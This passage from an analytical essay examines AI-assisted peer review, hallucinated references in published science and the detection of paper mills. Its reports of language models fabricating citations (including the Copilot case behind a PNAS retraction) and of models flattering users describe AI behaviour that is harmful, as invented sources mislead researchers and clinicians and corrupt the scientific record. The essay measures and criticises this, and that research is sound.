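AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to both groups of papers, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. Controlling for research area barely changed this difference. However, human reviewers rated the AI-assisted papers much lower, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI assistance in writing from that of paper quality.

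Sharma and colleagues addressed this by comparing reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had at least one AI-assisted review and one human review. The AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.34 points higher than the human ones when the paper was AI-assisted, and 0.24 points higher when it wasn't. This reduced the apparent favouritism from 0.38 points to about 0.10, and the remaining difference was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.058).

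Most of the original gap seems to come from leniency towards weak papers in general. For example, suppose a reviewer gives every paper 6.5 without reading it. Human reviewers gave human-written papers 5.12 on average and AI-assisted papers 4.15, so this reviewer would look 1.38 points too generous to the first group and 2.35 points too generous to the second. It would seem to favour AI-assisted papers by almost a full point, even though it doesn't know which papers those are.

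GPT-4o came close to this when Sharma and colleagues had it review ICLR 2025 papers without human help. It gave nearly all of them between 6 and 7, whether people had thought them good or bad. Relative to human scores, it rated AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other papers. This difference disappeared among accepted papers, which varied less in quality. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the newer models that Li and colleagues used are better at separating good papers from bad ones.

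A small preference for AI-assisted papers could still exist. Sharma and colleagues also sorted papers by quality, using the score from one human review that they then excluded from the analysis. For papers of middling quality, a regression still showed about half a point of extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers. The comparison within papers found no significant preference at any level of quality, but each level had only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers, too few to rule out a small one.

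Emi's figures for ICLR 2026 are consistent with the leniency explanation. Scores were lower for papers with more AI-generated text and higher in reviews with more AI involvement. Emi took the lower scores for AI-generated text as a sign that AI does not prefer its own writing. But he didn't control for paper quality, so AI reviewers could have favoured AI prose and still given low scores to the weak papers that contained it.

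Whether a reviewer was biased towards AI-written papers or just lenient matters less for the scientific record than for an author who lost out to one. A lenient reviewer lets in more weak papers, and if AI systems write a growing share of those, more AI-written work gets in even without favouritism.

Area chairs catch some of these cases. Human reviews at ICLR agreed with the final decision 78 percent of the time, and AI-assisted ones 74 percent. Among papers that one human reviewer had scored 5, just below the acceptance line, about 92 percent of the AI-assisted reviews that disagreed with the decision had favoured a paper that the conference rejected. But chairs use AI too, and in 2025 up to 49 percent of their summaries showed signs of substantial AI writing. Given the same reviewer scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24 percent higher when the summary was AI-assisted. The chairs'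 decisions still differed from those a model made using the reviews. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o decide, it accepted 19 percent of a sample of papers, while the chairs had accepted 47 percent of the same sample.

### How well AI reviewers spot flaws

To test whether a reviewer notices unsound work, researchers need papers with known flaws. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, made some to test the system they had built for AAAI-26. They copied published papers from the previous year's conference and had a language model plant one error in each copy, 783 in all. The errors fell into five groups: argument, presentation, evaluation methods, technical correctness and claims to significance. Another model then decided whether each AI review had identified the planted error.

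The AAAI-26 system works in stages, one for each of those groups. It can run code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it. It caught 64 percent of the planted errors, while the same language model with a single prompt caught 43 percent. It did best on technical correctness, where it caught 76 percent of the errors, and worst on significance, where it caught 45 percent. The significance stage found 53 percent, but the final review left some of those out.

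This is good evidence that design matters, because a conference that relied on the single prompt would have missed an extra fifth of the errors. It is weaker evidence about how AI compares with people, since no human reviewers took the test. Errors that a language model invents may also be easier for another model to find than those scientists make. The test counted the errors a reviewer found but not its false alarms, so a reviewer could score well by complaining about everything. Baumann and colleagues cite false-alarm rates as high as 35 percent for existing error-finding tools. The AAAI-26 system gave no scores, so the test can't show whether spotting an error would have led to a rejection.

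Studies disagree widely on how closely AI scores match human ones. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human scores, although the AI reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.49. The AI reviewers also gave much higher scores, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude on papers to which people gave an average of 4.3. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 between a GPT model's scores and the average human score at the same conference, ICLR 2026. Li and colleagues found correlations from 0.40 to 0.59, but they left out borderline papers, which makes agreement easier.

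The results therefore seem to depend heavily on the choice of model, prompt and papers. Even the highest correlation, 0.62, means that the AI scores account for only about 38 percent of the variation in the human scores.

At ICLR 2026, at least 8,015 papers, or two in five submissions, received both a fully AI-generated review and one with a human contribution. Baumann and colleagues compared how well the scores from each kind of review predicted acceptance. If you pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the accepted one has the higher human score about 82 percent of the time and the higher AI score about 71 percent of the time (counting ties as half). That gap probably overstates the weakness of AI reviews. ICLR had told area chairs which reviews looked AI-generated, so the chairs may have given them less weight. Most papers also had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average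 of several scores is steadier than a single score.

### What authors and reviewers thought

The people who received AI reviews at AAAI-26 mostly liked them. Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and committee members, who rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of nine measures. Their largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising things the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors themselves (by 0.22).

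Committee members saw the two kinds of review as complementary. About 47 percent agreed that the AI review found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it missed something a human would probably have caught. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly, which matches the system's weak results on planted errors of significance.

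The survey was voluntary, and keen users of AI may have been more likely to answer. Authors were also more enthusiastic than committee members, perhaps because an AI review without a score was unlikely to get their paper rejected. Still, the reviews cost less than a dollar each. At that price, a list of possible technical errors is valuable to a reviewer with too many papers, even if some are false alarms, but nothing in the survey suggests that the reviewer should let the AI decide.

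Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required an AI system as the first author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three AI reviewers scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went on to a human expert, who didn't see the AI reviews. The organisers then accepted 48.

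The three models scored papers very differently. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4's 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.23. On the 79 papers that people also scored, GPT-5 differed from the human scores by 0.91 points on average, Claude by 1.09 and Gemini by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that it reported only the favourable results. But the AI reviewers also caught real mistakes, including an abstract that contradicted the paper's own findings and a statistic that differed between the text and a table. Some authors try to deceive AI reviewers, and the organisers caught two such submissions and accepted neither.

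GPT-5's low scores count against the idea that AI reviewers always score AI-written work generously. They don't show whether it favoured AI writing over human writing, because the conference had no human-written papers for comparison. The human experts also saw only papers that the AI reviewers had rated well, so nobody knows how many good papers the AI reviewers had rejected.

### The missing experiment

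Baumann and colleagues describe a randomised trial of AI assistance that the NeurIPS 2026 organisers designed. Some reviewers work alone, some use a language model however they like, and some get more structured help. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing which group wrote them. The trial includes only reviewers who have consented and papers whose authors have consented, and NeurIPS records the reviewers' exchanges with the model. This design can show whether AI assistance makes reviews better, but an experiment would also have to vary the writing to show whether AI reviewers prefer AI writing.

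The simplest way would be to prepare two versions of each paper, one in a person's prose and one in a model's, with identical methods and results. AI and human reviewers would score them without knowing which was which. The measure of favouritism would be

AI reviewers' preference for AI prose, relative to human reviewers, is the AI reviewers' score for AI prose minus their score for human prose, less the same difference for human reviewers.

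Subtracting the human reaction removes the credit that clearer writing deserves, at least as people judge it. Half of the papers should also contain a serious flaw known to the organisers, such as a planted error in the reasoning or a result that failed to replicate. The difference between the scores for sound and flawed papers would then show how well each kind of reviewer detects unsound work, and whether AI prose helps hide the flaws.

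Suitable papers are no longer scarce. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (2026), NeurIPS reported that for 273 of 969 submissions, Pangram's detector found AI-generated text in every section it checked. Getting enough reviews is harder, because individual scores at ICLR typically differ from the average by about 1.7 points. An experiment would need about 9,000 reviews for each of the four combinations of reviewer and prose to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a preference of 0.1 points, the size that remained in the comparison by Sharma and colleagues. Detecting a preference of 0.25 points would take about 1,450 per combination. Both numbers assume that every review covers a different paper, and they would be lower if the same papers were used for all four combinations. ICLR alone collected more than 76,000 reviews in 2026.

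## Whether invented references enter the record and stay there

Several teams have counted hallucinated references in published work. They could do this because whether a cited paper exists is a matter of fact, whereas reviewers often disagree about whether a paper is sound.

A language model without a search tool produces references the way it produces any other text, by predicting plausible words. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models for references on set topics and looked them up in three databases. The share of references that Naser could not confirm ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model did worse when asked for recent works than for classic ones, which probably appear more often in training data.

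Search tools reduce the number of invented references. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) found that ChatGPT's Deep Research mode invented far fewer than ordinary chat models. But many authors use ordinary chatbots and don't check the references they get. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5 percent pasted reference data into their papers unchecked.

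### Counting the excess

Zhao and colleagues took 111 million references from papers in four archives and searched for each title in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1 percent. They then used a language model to remove entries that weren't academic works, such as news stories, which left 2.33 percent unmatched. Extracting the titles again more carefully reduced that to 1.54 percent. Finally, they searched Google Scholar, which covers more than the other two indexes.

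An unmatched reference may be real, such as an obscure thesis that no index lists or a title that the software cut in half. The 1.54 percent of 111 million references left unmatched before the Google Scholar step would be about 1.7 million. Papers contained unmatched references long before ChatGPT, so Zhao and colleagues used the years before 2023 as a baseline. If 1.0 percent of references were unmatched in 2021 and 1.4 percent in 2025, they would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to hallucination, without identifying which references were invented.

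The unmatched rate was fairly steady until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess looked like this:

| Archive | References checked, all years | Excess over baseline | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

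Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in the four archives in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to December. Nearly two thirds of the monthly total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined only one in ten recent papers, so the estimate depends heavily on that sample.

Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound, because they match references by title only and allow for spelling and formatting errors. But a baseline corrects only for errors that stay constant. If researchers began citing more blog posts and software after 2022, and the filter missed some of these, the excess would grow even if no references were hallucinated. Zhao and colleagues got similar results from several alternative versions of the analysis. They also found more unmatched references in arXiv subfields with more AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same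 pattern among individual papers. AI is the most likely cause of most of the rise, although the exact size of the rise is less certain than a six-digit estimate suggests.

### The Lancet and Nature counts

Maxim Topaz and colleagues published their audit of biomedical papers as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They looked for individual fabricated references instead of estimating an excess. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from a news service at the University of Minnesota, describes the method. Many references carry an identifier, a number that leads to the paper's record in an index. The team's software fetched that record and compared it with the details in the reference. It discarded mismatches that were likely false alarms, then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference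 counted as fabricated only if none of the four listed its title.

In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 by 2025 and to one in 277 between 1 January and 18 February 2026, about ten times the 2023 level. The often-quoted twelvefold rise is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025.

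Retraction Watch puts the total at 4,406 fabricated references, but a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, which had a researcher on the team, gives 4,046, in 2,810 papers. CIDRAP and The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* also give 4,046, so Retraction Watch seems to have swapped two digits.

Reports also differ on how often the system was right. CIDRAP gives its precision as 91 percent, meaning that about nine in ten of the references it flagged were really fabricated. The Slop News, a less reliable source, says that human reviewers confirmed only about seven in ten of 500 flagged references. The lower figure would be hard to reconcile with the trend. If 30 percent of the 4,046 were false alarms, spread evenly over time, they would amount to about 4.9 per 10,000 papers, more than all the fabricated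 references the team reported for 2023. The rise is too large for a steady rate of false alarms to explain.

A month earlier, *Nature* had published an estimate for the whole scientific literature, made with Grounded AI, a company that screens references. According to The Slop News, checks of more than 4,000 publications from 2025 confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of them, or about 1.6 percent. At that rate, more than 110,000 of that year's publications would contain an invalid reference. With only 65 confirmed cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 85,000 to 140,000 even if the sample was random. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because large publishers can afford more screening than small ones.

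### Why the totals disagree

The 147,000 figure is for references in four archives and the 110,000 figure is for publications everywhere, so the two aren't directly comparable. The gap between Topaz and Zhao is more puzzling, because both studied PubMed Central. Papers in Zhao's sample had about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27 percent means roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. A few months later, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000, about 27 times fewer.

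Much of the gap probably comes from the identifiers. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so an invented reference could enter the Lancet audit only if it carried another work's identifier. A reader commenting at Retraction Watch suggested that publishers' software may attach these identifiers by mistake when looking for the closest match. The audit left out references without usable identifiers, almost a quarter of the total, and invented references are probably much more common among them. Practical Neurology lists this exclusion as a limitation and notes that the team estimated the system's precision but not its recall, the share of all fabricated references that it caught. The audit is therefore good evidence that invented references have increased, but it doesn't reliably show how many there are.

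Zhao's estimate could also be too high, and a correction to a smaller study shows how easily that can happen. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter posted a preprint reporting that 17.0 percent of citations in 50 surveys of AI research could not be traced to a source. After a reader asked how that figure fitted with the preprint's own breakdown of errors, İlter rechecked the work. He withdrew the figure that November in a new version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026).

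The original software read references from PDFs, where spaces between words often disappear. It joined identifiers to the web addresses after them, failed to find the combined string, and labelled the reference a hallucination. It also treated fragments of tables as citations and extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Of the 939 citations it called phantoms, İlter traced 731 to entries in the papers' source files, and none was fabricated.

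İlter then read the references directly from the source files and examined the doubtful ones by hand, with help from an AI assistant. Of 9,012 references, 13 (0.14 percent) were fabricated. The original audit had flagged real works as fabricated and missed all 13 of these, nine of which were in papers from which it had extracted no references.

Zhao and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem, since PDF errors that were equally common before 2023 cancel out. They also took references from source files for 61 percent of arXiv papers. Still, their estimate of 0.39 percent for arXiv is nearly three times İlter's, even though they found that computer science has more hallucinated references than most fields. İlter's margin of error, 0.08 to 0.25 percent, is calculated as if every reference were independent. But eleven of the 13 came from two papers, so a different set of 50 surveys could easily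 have given a much higher or lower rate.

Other audits report the share of papers affected, which is easier to compare with *Nature*'s estimate. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Hua and colleagues (2026) manually identified invented references in papers from a computing-education conference, finding 3 in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3 percent of papers had at least one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences, where the share rose from 0.28 percent in 2024 to 2.59 percent in 2025. People in these fields use AI heavily, so an estimate of 1.6 percent for science as a whole is plausible.

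### Who cites them and who gets the credit

Invented references usually make up a small share of an affected paper's reference list. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period Zhao and colleagues studied, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. İlter's results fit this pattern, since the worst paper contained 7 fabricated references out of 336. This is probably because a chatbot suggests a mixture of real and invented works, and the author accepts some without looking them up.

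Zhao and colleagues compared the last authors on papers with hallucinated references, who in many fields are the senior researchers, with others who published in the same field at the same time. For arXiv papers, these last authors had published 62.1 percent fewer papers before 2023 than the comparison group. The gap was 73.2 percent for SSRN and 27.4 percent for PubMed Central. Hallucinated references were also more common in papers by one author or a small team, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list before submission.

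By 2025 the less experienced authors had largely caught up in output. Those on arXiv had nearly doubled their publication rate relative to the comparison group. AI may have helped them write more, as other studies suggest. People who are less likely to recognise an invented title are therefore adding more papers to the record than before.

Some hallucinated references name authors who don't exist, but those that name real people mostly credit researchers who are already prominent. The authors Zhao and colleagues could match to a real person had 68.8 percent more publications and 58.3 percent more citations than authors in comparable real references. Male names were also somewhat more common in the hallucinated references. The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors.

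Researchers rarely hear that someone has cited them for work they never did. In Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), Sarah Richardson describes her surprise when the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to her about one such case. An expert who happened to read the citing paper would notice, but invented works look ordinary. İlter found that nine of the 13 combined parts of real publications, and he calls these chimeric references. One used the name of a real system, ContrastiveMix, with a new subtitle and three authors who had nothing to do with it. Two others had the correct arXiv number of the work they distorted, so anyone who clicked the link would have found a real paper on the right subject.

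### How well they survive

Volunteer moderators and automated tools screen submissions to arXiv before they appear. Zhao and colleagues obtained data on 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected, and found that hallucinated references were about 4.5 times as common in them as in accepted manuscripts. Moderation therefore keeps out some invented references, although moderators don't systematically check references and probably reject these papers for other faults. But an estimated 78.8 percent of the non-existent references still got through, because arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects.

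Journals did little better at removing invented references. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, checked the published versions, and found that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained. They couldn't be certain that any particular reference was invented, so some of those that remained may be real works that editors had no reason to remove. The figure also covers only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it doesn't mean that 85 percent of all invented references reach a journal. In PubMed Central, the highest-ranked journals had fewer hallucinated references and the lowest-ranked had more, but prestige made no consistent difference among the many journals in between.

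When Topaz and colleagues conducted their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers. Many of these papers were only a few months old, and possibly nobody had told the publishers about them. The figure is therefore better evidence that publishers weren't checking for invented references than that they refused to act.

Some retractions have followed individual complaints or checks. In July 2026, PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain nine months after publishing it. 李 and 梅 (2026) explain in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?") that the commentary's authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references in the commentary did not exist. If the identifiers were genuine, Copilot replaced real sources with invented ones. The authors had also used an AI-generated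 figure, which broke the journal's rules.

### The dispute over retraction

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argued alongside the Lancet letter that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They wrote that authors are responsible for everything in a paper and that the threat of retraction would make people check. Some researchers commenting at Retraction Watch went further and said that an invented reference proves the author hasn't read the literature, so nothing else in the paper deserves trust.

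David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision to retract or correct a paper should depend on how much the reference matters to the results. Topaz agrees. He would retract a paper on bladder surgery in which 18 of the 30 references his team checked were fabricated, but would usually correct a paper with a single invented source in its introduction. The choice affects most of the papers his team found, since 2,564 of them had one or two fabricated references and only 246 had more (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*).

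In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini ask when an invented reference amounts to misconduct, which usually means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. It may be fabrication when citations serve as data, as in a review that counts how many studies support a treatment. It isn't plagiarism, because it takes no credit from anyone.

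Retracting every paper that contains an invented reference would also remove sound experiments. But judging each case takes time, and meanwhile others can copy the reference. A quick correction that deletes the reference would prevent further copying from the paper and leave the decision about retraction for later. The Decoder reports that people who submit unchecked AI output to arXiv, including hallucinated references, risk a one-year ban.

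### How an invented work gains a history

Once a paper cites an invented work, Google Scholar may list it, and the next author who looks up the title may take the entry as evidence that the work exists and cite it too. After a few rounds, the invented work has more citations than many real works.

Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar entries that match no real publication have become much more common since 2024 among references from all four archives. Topaz has said that other papers already cite some of the references his team found, and the University of Eastern Finland adds that some appear in systematic reviews that inform patient care, but neither gives a number.

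Repeated citations of an invented reference don't prove copying, because two authors who ask the same chatbot the same question might receive the same invented title. In Naser's experiment, when at least three models named the same work, it was real 95.6 percent of the time, so several models occasionally agreed on a work that Naser couldn't confirm. İlter suggests using chimeric references to trace copying, because a particular combination of wrong authors, title and venue is unlikely to arise twice by chance. No one has yet done this on a large scale.

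Whatever their origin, these entries make later audits less reliable. Like Zhao's audit, the Lancet audit relied on Google Scholar, so it could count an invented work as real. Kathryn Weber-Boer of the research-data company Digital Science told *Nature* that this probably led the Lancet audit to undercount. If a share g of invented titles has gained a convincing entry, an audit that would otherwise find a rate h finds h(1 − g). If g rose from 10 to 50 percent while h stayed the same, the measured rate would fall by 44 percent. A future audit could therefore report a lower rate only because authors had copied invented references often enough to give more of them entries. Auditors can avoid this by accepting a work only if they can find its text or a publisher's record, although they would then reject some real but obscure works.

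### Real papers cited for things they don't say

New invented references may soon become rare. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more") that the newest models in a Stanford study almost never produced them. The large audits end in August 2025 and February 2026, too early to show whether published papers have improved. Authors also still use older and cheaper models, and papers written with them will keep appearing for some time.

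Better models would do less to prevent citations of real papers for claims they don't support. Hosseini worries more about flawed citations such as these, and he called the Lancet audit "simplistic" because it treated essential and incidental references alike. A misused reference passes every test described so far because the paper exists, the identifier works and the authors are correct. Only someone who reads the paper will discover that it doesn't support the claim. Zhao and colleagues accept that this kind of error is more common than invented titles.

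The misuse of references is also older than AI. CIDRAP quotes Topaz and colleagues as saying that about one in four references in medical journals contains an error. Many of these errors are harmless, such as wrong page numbers or misspelt names. But even if only a small fraction of the references with errors misrepresent their sources, they would far outnumber the invented references, so Hosseini is probably right that misuse is the larger problem. It is much harder to say whether AI has made misuse worse, because nobody has a baseline for it like the one Zhao and colleagues built for missing titles.

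A 2009 study in the BMJ shows how much damage real references can do. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced the belief that beta-amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. He mapped 242 papers concerning this belief and the 675 citations between them.

Ten early papers contained original data on the question. Four supported the belief and six weakened or contradicted it, yet the four received 94 percent of the citations. Review articles then repeated the claim and cited one another, which made it look better supported without adding evidence. Some authors cited a paper that had only proposed the idea as if it had proved it. Later researchers saw many papers behind the claim and used it in applications for government grants.

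Greenberg's example did not depend on invented papers, and a reference checker would have approved nearly every citation in it. An invented reference is less dangerous in one way, because a reader who follows the chain of citations to its end finds nothing, while Greenberg's readers would have found real experiments that seemed to settle the matter. But his study also shows that researchers seldom follow a chain to its end, so an invented work that several papers cite could gain authority in the same way, with no data behind it. No one has yet documented a scientific belief that grew from an invented reference.

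## Whether paper mills can be detected

Anyone who looks up an invented reference can discover that the work doesn't exist. Papers from paper mills are harder to catch because they do exist, they carry valid identifiers and many have passed peer review. Their data may still be fabricated or their conclusions worthless.

### How a paper mill works

A mill's customers are researchers who need publications to get a job or a promotion. Sami reports in *Behind China’s retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives* that Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, calls the business "literally organized crime". He blames careers that depend on how often people publish and are cited.

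Many mills seem to work from templates, with ready-made sentences in which only the gene, drug or type of cancer changes. They add fabricated data or images from earlier papers, then sell places in the author list. According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* (2026), written by a journal's editor-in-chief, the first and last places cost the most, and the price goes up once a journal has accepted the paper. Some journals let authors suggest reviewers, and *Journal of Global Health's GUidelines for Authors* (2026) warns that these reviewers may be members of the mill using made-up email addresses.

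Some of this trade is public. In *Opening Pandora's box*, Pirelli (2026) collected offers for more than 4,000 paper titles or topics from over 200 social media channels. Pirelli compared them with the proceedings of conferences run by IEEE, an engineering association, and found 2,062 published papers. These papers made up almost a quarter of one conference's proceedings.

Paper mills used to pay people with doctorates to prepare manuscripts, but some now have AI write them more cheaply. Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, argues that the cost of one more fraudulent paper is falling towards zero while peer review remains expensive. Mills also have less reason to copy published text, which plagiarism checkers can detect, because a language model can word the same template differently for every customer.

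### Formulaic papers from open health data

A paper mill can download real data instead of fabricating it. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 Americans in each two-year round, and anyone can use the results. The latest round has over 700 variables. In *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, Mainous (2025) suspects that some groups correlate one variable with another until they find a statistically significant relationship.

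*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 NHANES papers that each linked a single factor to a health condition. Journals published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to early October.

Depression was the condition studied most often, with 28 papers linking it to factors such as vitamin C, blood cadmium and bad teeth. Each reported a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. But testing 100 irrelevant factors at that threshold will produce about five significant results by chance. After Suchak and colleagues corrected for all 28 tests using the same survey, only 13 results remained significant. Their correction is strict, but it accounts only for published tests. If the researchers tried many other factors and discarded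 the failures, some of the remaining 13 results could also be flukes.

Many of these papers also repeat one another. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 411 NHANES papers that tested the same factor and condition as at least one other paper. The number published each year rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

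The pattern extends well beyond NHANES. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, checked 36 health and biomedical datasets and found nine whose use had risen far above its earlier trend. The number of papers based on these nine rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, about 11,600 more than the trend predicted. One of the nine is the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates deaths and illness around the world. The number of papers mentioning it grew 3.2-fold, and the share with "trends" in the title rose from 13 to 27 percent. Rudan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, question whether such papers count as original research when they mostly republish extracts from the study's tables.

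It would be wrong to call all 11,600 extra papers fraudulent. Spick and colleagues admit they can't tell a mill from many individuals who each use a language model to write the same kind of paper. Some growth has innocent causes, such as new data releases from UK Biobank, another of the nine. A formulaic paper may use real data and calculate everything correctly, but it can still mislead readers because nobody reports how many other relationships the authors tried.

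### How fast the business is growing

Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, looked for the organisations behind the papers. They started with the journal PLOS ONE, which names the editor who handled each article. For each of 18,329 editors, they tested whether more of the articles the editor accepted were later retracted, or criticised on the discussion site PubPeer, than chance would explain. They also looked for authors whose papers went to the flagged editors unusually often.

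Forty-five PLOS ONE editors, a quarter of one percent of the total, handled 1.3 percent of the journal's articles but 30 percent of its retracted ones. Twenty-five of them also wrote articles that the journal retracted. One group of editors, based in four countries, sent most of their own submissions to one another, and the journal has since retracted more than half of the articles this group accepted. This pattern is hard to explain without cooperation.

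When an index drops a journal, companies that sell publication in it move to another. Richardson and colleagues used archived web pages to follow one such company, ARDA, which advertises guaranteed publication. Its list of journals grew from 14 in 2018 to 86 in 2024. One of them, a journal about HIV care, published an article on roasting hazelnuts. The index Scopus later dropped a third of the ARDA-listed journals it covered in 2020, compared with 0.5 percent of all its journals. ARDA then replaced many of the dropped journals with new ones.

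Richardson and colleagues measured the growth of suspected mill papers by combining several experts' lists, which contained 32,786 papers in all. The number published each year doubled every 1.5 years, while retractions doubled every 3.3 years and all scientific papers every 15 years. At those rates, suspected mill papers would increase 16-fold in six years, retractions 3.5-fold and all papers by about a third.

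The lists include only papers that someone has noticed, and more people are looking than before, so better detection may explain part of the increase. The growth rates are based on trends up to about 2020, before ChatGPT, so language models can't have caused them. AI is making an existing, fast-growing business cheaper to run.

### Phrases, images and networks

The easiest signs to search for are what researchers call tortured phrases, odd substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". They appeared because mills used software that replaced words with synonyms to get copied text past plagiarism checkers. Few honest authors would write such a phrase, so a match is good evidence that something is wrong. But language models can reword text without these blunders, and Spick and colleagues note that formulaic dataset papers rarely contain them.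 This method therefore works best on older papers.

Duplicated images are strong evidence because two different experiments shouldn't produce the same photograph. Richardson and colleagues linked 2,213 papers that shared images, in groups of up to 622. Papers with the same images usually appeared around the same time and with the same publishers, as we would expect if a mill produced them in batches. Comparing images won't help with a dataset paper that has only charts, or with a mill that generates a new image for each paper.

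Authorship and citation networks can expose the business even when each paper looks normal. The papers that Pirelli traced to advertisements had authors from unusually varied institutions, and they most often had six authors. Better prose can't hide patterns like these. But researchers need to know who edited, reviewed and wrote each paper, and many journals don't name their editors. Even at PLOS ONE, Richardson and colleagues could reliably identify only 8.8 percent of authors. Honest researchers in a small field also review and cite one another, so a dense network needs further investigation. (Hallucinated references can be another warning sign, although honest authors paste them in too.)

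### A screening tool for cancer research

Text classifiers, which learn to sort documents from labelled examples, can screen far more papers. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) built one from BERT, an older and fairly small language model, in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. They trained and tested it on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 cancer papers retracted as paper-mill products and 2,202 controls they presumed genuine. The tool scores each sentence by how closely it resembles the retracted papers, then averages the scores.

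The tool flagged 87 percent of mill papers (its sensitivity) and cleared 96 percent of controls (its specificity) when tested on papers held out from training. In a second test, on 3,094 papers that image experts had listed as suspicious and 3,100 new controls, it flagged 87 percent of the suspicious papers and cleared 99 percent of the controls.

Scancar and colleagues then screened 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and the tool flagged 261,245, or 9.87 percent. The flagged share rose from about 1 percent in the early 2000s to more than 15 percent in the early 2020s. In 2022 it exceeded 10 percent even in the most-cited tenth of journals. Scancar and colleagues stress that a flag means only that a paper's wording resembles that of retracted mill papers.

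### How many flagged papers are fraudulent

A detector can classify most papers correctly even when most of the papers it flags are honest. Suppose 500 of 10,000 papers are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while clearing 95 percent of honest papers. It flags 450 fraudulent papers and 475 of the 9,500 honest ones, so only 49 percent of the flagged papers are fraudulent.

In general, if a share p of papers is fraudulent, the share of flags that are correct is

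p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)].

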